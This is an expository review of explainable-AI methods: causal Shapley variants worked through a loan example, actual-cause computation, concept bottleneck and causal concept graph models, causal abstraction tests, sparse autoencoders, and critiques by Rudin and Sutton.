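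Other researchers build causal links into the search for counterfactual explanations. Krauss, Balbino and Nobre (2025), in *Causal CSSE*, use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising candidates, and take into account the causal relationships between attributes. For our applicant, such a search should favour an income of $85,000 with savings of $28,000 over an income of $100,000 with savings unchanged at $25,000. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, removes the opaque model and combines causal learning with models that people can read. He reports competitive results for both prediction and what-if questions.

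### Dividing the score between income and savings

A different kind of explanation divides a prediction among the inputs. The most popular method uses Shapley values, which come from the problem in game theory of how to share a team's earnings among its members. The method adds inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages the results over every possible order. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

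φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when we know only the inputs in S. The values always add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score.

In Karimi and colleagues' simulated population, the average income is $100,000 and the average savings are $30,000, which gives an average score of 250,000. Our applicant's score of 200,000 is 50,000 lower. How much of the difference we attribute to each input depends on how we calculate v(S), in particular on what we assume about inputs we haven't added yet.

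Marginal Shapley values ignore all connections between the inputs. Her income is $25,000 below average, which lowers the score by 25,000. Her savings are $5,000 below average, which lowers it by 5 × 5,000 = 25,000. The order in which the inputs are added makes no difference, so each input gets −25,000.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(S) as the expected score after an intervention that sets the inputs in S to this person's values. The order now matters:

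- *Income first.* Setting income to 75,000 lowers expected savings to 22,500 and the expected score to 187,500, so income gets −62,500. Her actual savings are 2,500 higher than expected for her income, so savings get +12,500.
- *Savings first.* Setting savings to 25,000 has no effect on income, so savings get −25,000. Adding her income then lowers the score by another 25,000.

Averaging the two orders gives −43,750 for income and −6,250 for savings. Heskes and colleagues' method can also divide income's share into a direct part of −25,000 and an indirect part of −18,750 that comes through savings.

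Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In our example this leaves just one order, with income first. Income gets −62,500, because the applicant's income is 25,000 dollars below average and each dollar counts for 2.5 points. Savings get +12,500, because she saves more than other people with the same income.

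Conditional Shapley values use correlations instead of interventions. They calculate v(S) by averaging over people who share the known values. In the simulated population, people with savings of $25,000 earn about $84,000 on average, so learning the applicant's savings lowers our estimate of her income, even though low savings don't cause low income.

| Version | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
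|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −25,000 | −25,000 | How did each number we entered affect the formula's output? |
| Conditional | about −36,000 | about −14,000 | What does each fact about her suggest about her score? |
| Causal | −43,750 | −6,250 | How would setting each feature in the world change the score, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric | −62,500 | +12,500 | How much follows from her income, and what do her savings add to that? |

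Asymmetric Shapley values can reveal causes that act mainly through other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They needed only a rough causal order, not a complete graph, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

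The same dependence on order can be a drawback. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of 1/4. If someone adds a causal link from one input to the other with an effect of zero, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2. The causal values stay at 1/4 each, which is correct because the link has no effect.

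### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use causal reasoning to defend marginal values, the version that ignores causal links between features. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A pay rise may increase our applicant's savings, but typing a higher income into the application form leaves the savings field as it was. To find out how the model uses income, we should therefore change the income field and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. In symbols,

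E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where f is the model and X_rest stands for the inputs outside S. The right-hand side is the marginal version of v(S). The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs determine the output.

They also show how conditional values can mislead. Suppose a model returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, both inputs are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values give 0.25 of this to each input, even though the model never uses the second. Marginal values give the second input 0.

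Heskes and colleagues accept the logic but choose not to separate true features from inputs, because marginal values leave out indirect effects. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature but mostly ignores the season. Marginal values give the same explanation for two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter. People would find 13°C mild for winter and cool for autumn, and would want the explanation to take the season into account.

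This is a reasonable choice for explaining what happens in the world, but it changes what the explanation is about. An auditor who wants to know how heavily the lender's formula weighs income needs the direct figure of 1 point per dollar. The applicant needs the total figure of 2.5, because her savings will rise with her salary, but it would be wrong to present that figure as the formula's weight on income. In the bicycle example, causal values would give the season credit even if the model ignored it, so an auditor can't use them to check which inputs a model relies on.

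Janzing and colleagues' argument therefore limits the view that every explanation needs a causal model of the world. Explaining how a machine-learning model uses its inputs is a causal task, as Karimi holds, but the relevant causal system is the model itself, and we can experiment on it freely.

In practice, however, marginal values can test the model on people who could not exist, because they combine one person's income with other people's savings. Frye and colleagues found that their census data could produce someone who had never married but was listed as a husband. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because of this problem. It advises researchers always to name the version they use.

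Even the names can cause confusion. "Interventional" Shapley values are usually the marginal ones, although causal values also use interventions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as two names for the same quantity. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), by contrast, causal Shapley values explain a predictive model, while do-Shapley values explain the process that generates the real outcome. For the lender, the real outcome would be repayment, not the score. *CAS* (2026) makes the same distinction with formulas. Ordinary attribution explains f(x) − f_base, the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. *CAS* instead explains

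E[ Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x ],

the expected difference in the real outcome Y between two interventions, a₁ and a₀, for people with features x.

These methods also differ in how much causal knowledge they need. Asymmetric and causal values need only a partial order of causes, according to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), whereas do-Shapley values need a full causal graph. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user supplies the order and, for causal values, states which groups of features have hidden common causes. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from data, which is hard to do reliably.

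A full graph allows further refinements. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* gives credit to each arrow, so the effect of income through savings would be listed separately from its direct effect on the score. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses the graph to avoid unnecessary calculations. For instance, if income affected the score only through savings, setting income would make no difference once savings were fixed, and a program could skip the combination of the two.

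### The facts that caused a decision

Shapley values give every input a number, but someone who asks why the lender rejected them may want to know which facts made the difference. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, answer this with a definition of "actual cause" by Halpern and Pearl. A set of facts is an actual cause of a decision if it meets three conditions:

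- The facts are true and the model made the decision.
- Changing these facts would change the decision, if necessary while holding some other facts at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set would be enough.

Their loan example has five yes-or-no features. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure (lending without collateral). A neural network predicts a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. Changing high expenses to low, and letting the causal equations update the other features, lowers the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause of the high-risk classification.

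The negative cashflow is also an actual cause of the high risk, but only if we hold another fact fixed. Under the example's invented equations, removing this applicant's negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure, which would keep the risk high. If we hold unsecured exposure at "no", removing the negative cashflow lowers the risk to below 0.5, an effect that the new exposure would otherwise hide.

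Checking every set of facts soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Strobel and colleagues check many combinations at once by calculating a lower and an upper bound on the network's output for a whole group of them. If the entire range is above 0.5, nothing in the group changes the decision, so the program discards the group. If the entire range is below 0.5, the program has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. For high income, the initial range is 0.08 to 1.00, so the program splits the group into four smaller ones. The ranges for all four are entirely above 0.5, so high income is not a cause by itself.

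With a limit of three minutes per case, the program found every minimal cause in all tests with up to 28 yes-or-no features, while checking combinations one by one worked only up to 20. Of the cases the program completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so giving a single reason would often leave out equally valid ones. The method does not yet handle continuous quantities such as the incomes in our running example.

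Strobel and colleagues also applied it to a network that selects households for checks on errors in US food benefits. They built the causal model from the federal regulation that governs eligibility, which is probably a firmer basis than most causal graphs have. With this model, the median number of reported causes per household was 23, which is still a lot for a caseworker to read. When they ignored the causal links between inputs, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model.

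## Neural networks with causal models of their concepts

To explain a prediction with a causal model, researchers need variables that mean something to people. A lender's model already has such variables, like income and savings, so researchers can draw arrows between them. A knee X-ray consists of pixels, and knowing how a diagnosis would change if one pixel were brighter wouldn't help a doctor. For images like this, researchers can design a network that has to compute named concepts as an intermediate step, or they can take a trained network and test whether its internal states behave like the variables in a causal model.

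### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into a list of concepts, and the second part, f, turns that list into a prediction:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

The second part receives only the concepts. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten findings that radiologists rate, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the prediction was a grade of arthritis. For bird photographs, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the prediction was one of 200 species.

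To build such a model, the team took an ordinary network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the concept errors),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. This requires examples that people have labelled with concepts. The team also tried training the two parts separately, with f learning from the true concepts.

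The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. For X-rays, the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. For birds, the jointly trained model got 19.9% of species wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. The team then pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species. The bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong on these images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as a wing colour, so the concepts were less closely tied to any one background.

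The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that the model mistook an artefact for a bone spur, she can change the bone-spur value, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and the bird simulation assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) adds that the value of such corrections depends on which concepts and cases people check.

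Corrections can also fail. When λ was very small, the units no longer matched their concepts well, and replacing their values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Separate training made corrections most effective, but for X-rays it gave slightly worse predictions when no corrections were made.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a caption, a written description of the image, as the bottleneck. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 most misclassified classes. This shows that the caption affects the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much a person unsure of the class could help, because choosing the concept requires knowing the correct class.

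Koh and colleagues stress that a correction is an intervention on the model, not on the knee. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the prediction, even though producing swelling in the patient would not give her arthritis.

### A causal graph among the concepts

In a plain bottleneck, every concept feeds directly into the label and no concept feeds into another. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lung cancer model whose concepts include smoking and coughing. A reader could wrongly conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer. The flat design also limits the effect of corrections, because correcting the model's value for smoking changes its prediction for cancer but not its estimate for bronchitis.

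Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, have the network learn a graph among the concepts and the label:

1. For each variable, the network computes a hidden list of numbers from the input and uses it to make a first estimate.
2. It predicts each variable again from that variable's own hidden list and the first estimates of the others. Every possible arrow has a learned weight, which starts from a measure of how well one label predicts the other in the data.
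3. Training removes weak arrows and penalises loops.
4. After training, the program follows the arrows. It computes each variable from its parents in the graph and its own hidden list.

On CelebA, a collection of portraits labelled with facial attributes, this method got 78.2% of labels right, compared with 79.0% for a plain bottleneck and 79.6% for an ordinary network. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 93.3%, 92.2% and 94.9%. The graph made more difference when variables were corrected. After seven corrections on CelebA, accuracy on the remaining variables rose by about 15 percentage points. A plain bottleneck needed corrections to all its concepts for a similar gain.

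A user can also block an attribute's influence by fixing every variable it points to, so that changing the attribute no longer affects anything further along the graph. In tests on four datasets, blocking left none of the original effect in the graph models but about 98% or more in plain bottlenecks. The zero effect follows from how the graph models are built, so it confirms that the design works as intended but doesn't guarantee that a prediction is free of the attribute's influence. The hidden list for the label still comes from the whole photograph and may carry the same information.

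Dominici and colleagues say that their graph describes how the model reaches its predictions, not how the world works. On CelebA, for instance, the graph has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick" because the model predicts the second from the first. An auditor could use that arrow to spot a bias in the data, but it would be a poor explanation of why people wear lipstick.

De Felice and colleagues try to build a graph of the real causes. If nobody can supply the concepts, a language model suggests them, and a network trained on images and text then labels the examples. A standard algorithm searches the data for links between concepts, but leaves some links without a direction because the data fit either direction equally well. For each of these, they query a language model with access to relevant documents ten times about whether the link is causal and which way it points, and use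 the most common answer. This step reduced the number of mistaken links from 17 to 7 on a benchmark with 17 true links, but corrected none of the 22 mistakes on another with 66 true links.

Each concept with parents is then a weighted sum of them:

Vᵢ = Σ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ, summed over the parents j of concept i.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that bronchitis = 0.8 × smoker and breathlessness = 0.5 × bronchitis. If the network estimates "smoker" at 0.25, bronchitis is 0.2 and breathlessness is 0.1. When a doctor corrects "smoker" to 1, bronchitis rises to 0.8 and breathlessness to 0.4.

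Another set of networks chooses new weights for these sums for every input, so a doctor can read the sum for one patient but can't see why bronchitis had a weight of 0.5. De Felice and colleagues also prove that, with weights that vary by input, the design can approximate essentially any relationship, whatever graph it uses. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. In their tests, the learned graph and the true one gave similar accuracy.

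On chest X-rays, the method detected collapsed lungs with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary network and about 77% for plain bottlenecks. On birds, it was about two points below the ordinary network. With some concepts removed from a small lung-disease dataset, its accuracy was 70.8%, while a plain bottleneck's fell to 56.0%. The difference comes from leakage, in which information reaches the label through the variable weights rather than the named concepts.

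In another test, models had to classify coloured digits as odd or even. All odd digits were green in training, but the even ones were green in the test. Every model failed at first. Once the team supplied the true digit, De Felice and colleagues' model reached about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, because the language model had deleted the arrow between colour and oddness from the graph. This shows that the graph removed a false shortcut from the reasoning, but the practical benefit is small, since anyone who can supply the digit already knows whether it is odd.

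A causal graph of concepts can also be built post hoc. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) leave the opaque model unchanged and train a second model that links concepts to the opaque model's score. De Felice and colleagues object that the second model's outputs may differ from the original's. Dominici and colleagues add that even matching outputs would not show that the two models reach them in the same way.

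### Adding concepts to a frozen network

A network can label a concept correctly without using it in its prediction. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels every cardinal "has red plumage" but bases its prediction on the crest. The paper's method, CCW-Net, trains a network so that the concepts it reports are the ones that affect its output.

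The method freezes an existing network and replaces its final step. An encoder takes the numbers from the last hidden layer and produces one vector, a short list of numbers, for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in this case. An attention layer then produces the output from these vectors alone by computing weighted averages, to which a vector of length zero adds nothing.

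One test involved an aircraft that follows another. The concepts were lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and the outputs were pitch and roll commands. Suppose that lead pursuit and climb are active, that the expert's pitch command is 0.7, and that the output is 0 when all the vectors are zero. Training then has three aims besides accurate outputs and concepts:

- *Necessity.* Absent concepts should have no effect. Replacing the vector for "dive" with one typical of a dive should leave the output at 0.7.
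- *Sufficiency.* The separate effects of the active concepts should add up to the expert's command. If climb alone gives 0.5, lead pursuit alone should give 0.2.
- *Independence.* The effects of all the concepts together should equal the sum of their separate effects. If the separate effects add up to 0.7, the concepts together shouldn't give 0.9.

An optional fourth term prevents the prediction from depending on only one active concept. Another learned model generates the replacement vectors for the necessity aim, since nobody can observe the same moment with and without a dive. This aim seems to conflict with human correction, because it trains the output not to change when someone switches on a concept that was labelled absent.

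The method assumes that the list of concepts covers the main factors behind the output, that there are enough good labels, and that the replacement vectors are realistic. Rountree and colleagues don't have to assume that the concepts and the output have no hidden common causes, because the new layers compute the output only from the concepts. But this holds only for the output of the added layers, which is what the method explains and which can differ from the original network's output.

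On the two control tasks, the team swapped vectors between similar test cases that differed in one concept and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the share of the total effect that came from active concepts.

| Task | CCW-Net with the aims | CCW-Net without them | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (CW-Net) |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (CW-Net) |
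| Identifying birds | not used | 91.3% | 41.6% (concept bottleneck) |

CW-Net, an earlier method for adding concepts to a frozen network, did no better than if the effect had been spread evenly over all the concepts. Most of the improvement came from the new layers. The three aims added about six points for aircraft and two for driving, and the margins of error overlap in both cases. In driving, CCW-Net's actions also differed more from the expert's than CW-Net's did (an error of 0.042 against 0.0015), although both completed the task.

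The bird result used a simpler test, in which the team set each concept to "absent" and measured the change. This test favors CCW-Net because its absent concepts already have vectors close to zero. It's also debatable whether absent concepts should have no effect, since the lack of a red crest is a good reason not to call a bird a cardinal.

The experiments show that accurate concepts are not enough. In a separate set of aircraft runs, giving 10% of the examples wrong concept labels reduced the active concepts' share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

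### Testing a trained network by exchange

Causal abstraction tests whether a network that nobody designed around concepts carries out a causal model that a person has written down. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) divides the work into three stages: stating the causal model, matching its variables with parts of the network, and checking by experiment that the matched parts have the same effects as the variables. This is one way to group the network's parts, as Karimi calls for.

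Suppose a network adds three numbers, an example that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* also uses. We suspect that it adds the first two, stores the result in a group of neurons N, and then adds the third. The causal model is

P = X + Y, output = P + Z.

The test, called an interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the state of N, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
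3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the state of N with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is still 6, the exchange had no effect and our account is wrong. If it is 15, N probably holds the total of all three numbers. An output of 12 supports our account, but the output would also be 12 if N held Y + Z (1 + 11) or X + Z (2 + 10). Taking the recorded state from 4, 6, 9 separates the three accounts, which then predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively.

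One successful exchange is therefore weak evidence. By the definition in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the network and the causal model must agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs on which the two agree) / (pairs tested).

Neural networks often agree with a causal model only in part. The 2021 case study tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT carried out parts of the logical procedure the researchers had written down, while a simpler network showed no sign of it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compared each layer with causal models in which the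 network had added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. Single causal models were only partly faithful to the network, so the paper combined several.

A variable can be spread across many neurons instead of being stored in a fixed set of them. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers looked for it in a 256-dimensional subspace of each layer, which can mix many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines exchanges in general for states spread out in this way. This flexibility makes real variables easier to find, but a sufficiently flexible mapping can match a network to any algorithm.

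As *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) points out, researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which they can't do with brains or the weather. A wrong account of a network is therefore easier to refute than a wrong account of a disease, if researchers choose tests for which the possible accounts predict different results.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues automate that choice in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Their program keeps a set of candidate accounts, picks an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention below a cost limit can separate the remaining accounts. The team tested it on networks that classify images of coloured digits, in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. Ordinary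 networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the team edited a single digit, the networks missed the correct, shape-based answer 26% of the time.

The program needed 13.6 interventions per image on average to establish whether a network was responding to shape or colour. Its guarantee holds only if the true account is among the candidates. Some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the guarantee could then fail without warning. Twenty random extra interventions exposed 69% of these cases. As another check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. It cites work in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations even for such networks.

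### Training a network to pass the test

Researchers can also use the exchange as a training exercise, known as interchange intervention training. They choose in advance which part of the network should represent each variable. As *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) sets out, training then minimises

task loss + λ × exchange loss.

In the adding example, the program would replace the state of N as before. If the network then output 10 instead of 12, training would adjust the weights to reduce the difference. These steps would repeat for many pairs of inputs. Choosing N beforehand also prevents researchers from searching through mappings afterwards until one happens to fit.

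*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes, assigning parts of the network to nodes of a causal graph. It warns that different assignments can give different results, and states that an exchange loss of zero guarantees that the network carries out the causal model. The full guarantee requires zero loss on every possible pair of inputs, but training covers only a sample of them.

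The guarantee also covers only whether the network follows the causal model, not whether that model is accurate for the patient. If the graph left out the effect of exercise on blood sugar, a network that passed every exchange would still follow the wrong model. Rountree and colleagues consider it an advantage that CCW-Net doesn't require anyone to write down such a causal model, although people still have to choose and label the network's concepts.

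## The view that added structure is unnecessary or misleading

Every approach described so far adds something to a learned model, whether names for its neurons, a knowledge graph, causal equations or a layer of labelled concepts. Critics object to this for three reasons. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would replace an opaque model with one that people can read. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks want to discover a network's own features rather than match them to a list that people wrote beforehand. Others, following the computer scientist Richard Sutton, expect general learning methods with enough computing power to outperform structure that people build in by hand.

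### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates an opaque one. A perfect imitation could replace the opaque model, so any explanation that we still need must be wrong about that model in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody can tell from the explanation which group a particular person is in.

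An imitation of a model can match its outputs and still explain them incorrectly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear formula fitted to its scores could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't.

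Her alternative for the same task is a complete model in three rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

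(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar false-positive and false-negative rates, although COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin adds that people make typing errors when they enter so many. If they mistype 1% of inputs, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

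This result is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. A 2018 credit-risk contest run by the scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the readable and the explained models were equally accurate. In an earlier project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

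Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. With a finite dataset, many different models usually come close to the highest accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a conjecture, and even if it is true, the simple model may be hard to find.

The argument is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. A photograph has no such columns, and a short rule about pixels would not help anyone. For images, Rudin suggests prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To recognise a clay-coloured sparrow, the network scores how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the species. According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate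 as the opaque networks they were based on. The comparison does produce the answer, but the network has learned its own measure of similarity. A prototype network therefore explains much less than a three-rule model, because a person can see that two heads matched without knowing whether colour or shape was responsible.

People who build hybrids can reply that an explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model. Rudin's own example is the statement that a loan applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The lender can test this by changing the debt figure and running the model again. If the decision changes, the statement is exactly true of the model, although it leaves out nearly everything else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends the similar position that an explanation is a simpler model, to be judged by its answers to a chosen set of questions. Rudin thinks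 single statements like the one about debt give too little information for high-stakes use. For instance, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime was, and a judge who can't see that doesn't know how to adjust the score.

Her definition of a readable model also includes models constrained by causal or other knowledge of their subject, so it allows some hybrids. AnyBURL's rules over a knowledge graph would qualify, and they predicted about as well as embeddings did. Her criticism applies mainly to graphs attached to finished models. She objects that an explanation model gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one, and a knowledge graph adds a third thing to check.

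If Rudin is right, a serious search on any high-stakes dataset with meaningful columns should find a readable model about as accurate as the best opaque one. She admits that exceptions may exist but had not found one. The rarity of readable models in practice isn't evidence against her claim, because most people who use machine learning never try to build one, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Rudin proposes a rule that would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would also show how often those methods match opaque ones.

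### Features found inside the network

Researchers who search with a list of concepts can find only what is on the list. *Network Dissection*, for example, found units that responded to unlisted patterns. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, many researchers look for features first and name them afterwards.

Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has neurons, by representing each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. The autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions,

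x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ,

and training minimises

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × Σ |zⱼ|.

The second term pushes most of the weights z to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore leads to the solution with one active feature. Real autoencoders are much larger. For Google's language model Gemma 2, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions for 2,304 activations.

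Someone then examines the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Early work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later teams applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

Recent tests have been less encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four current types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly missed the rare features. This is a serious weakness because the method is meant to discover features that nobody thought to list.

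With a real network nobody knows the true features, so the team compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

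The remaining parts of the random versions could still learn, so the trained features may be meaningful, but the usual scores can't establish that they are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a related result, in which autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that simpler methods sometimes work better than sparse autoencoders. One benchmark tested ways to make a language model answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which adds the average difference in activations between languages to the model's own activations, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of using the right language and giving a relevant answer. The same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked best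 at different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

A successful edit can still mislead researchers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edited direction combined two components. One tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer by a route the network had not been using. A researcher who saw only the changed answer would have thought the concept had a role it didn't have. Lamsiyah and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for exploration, when researchers have not decided in advance what to look for.

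Supporters of prepared vocabularies can reply that a doctor learns nothing from an unnamed direction, so someone still has to describe the feature in human terms. Those descriptions need the same tests as the labels from concept induction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend checking them against near misses, which an ontology could supply. For a supposed crosswalk feature, these could be other road markings. Karimi's call to group a network's parts into variables that people understand, as causal abstraction does, also applies here.

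The case for discovered features would be much stronger if they clearly outperformed features from a randomised network or a partly random autoencoder, and if their descriptions correctly predicted the effects of editing the features on new inputs. So far, the random versions have scored similarly on the standard measures.

### General learning against hand-built knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods win in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s, and deep learning later reduced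 the role of human knowledge further.

According to Sutton, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems and seen early gains. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough eventually came from search and learning on a larger scale. He concedes that building in knowledge and scaling up computation don't have to conflict, but thinks they do in practice, because researchers who work on one have less time for the other and hand-built parts make a system harder to scale. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply. If that applies to trained networks, a short list of concepts or a small causal graph will leave out most of what a strong model uses.

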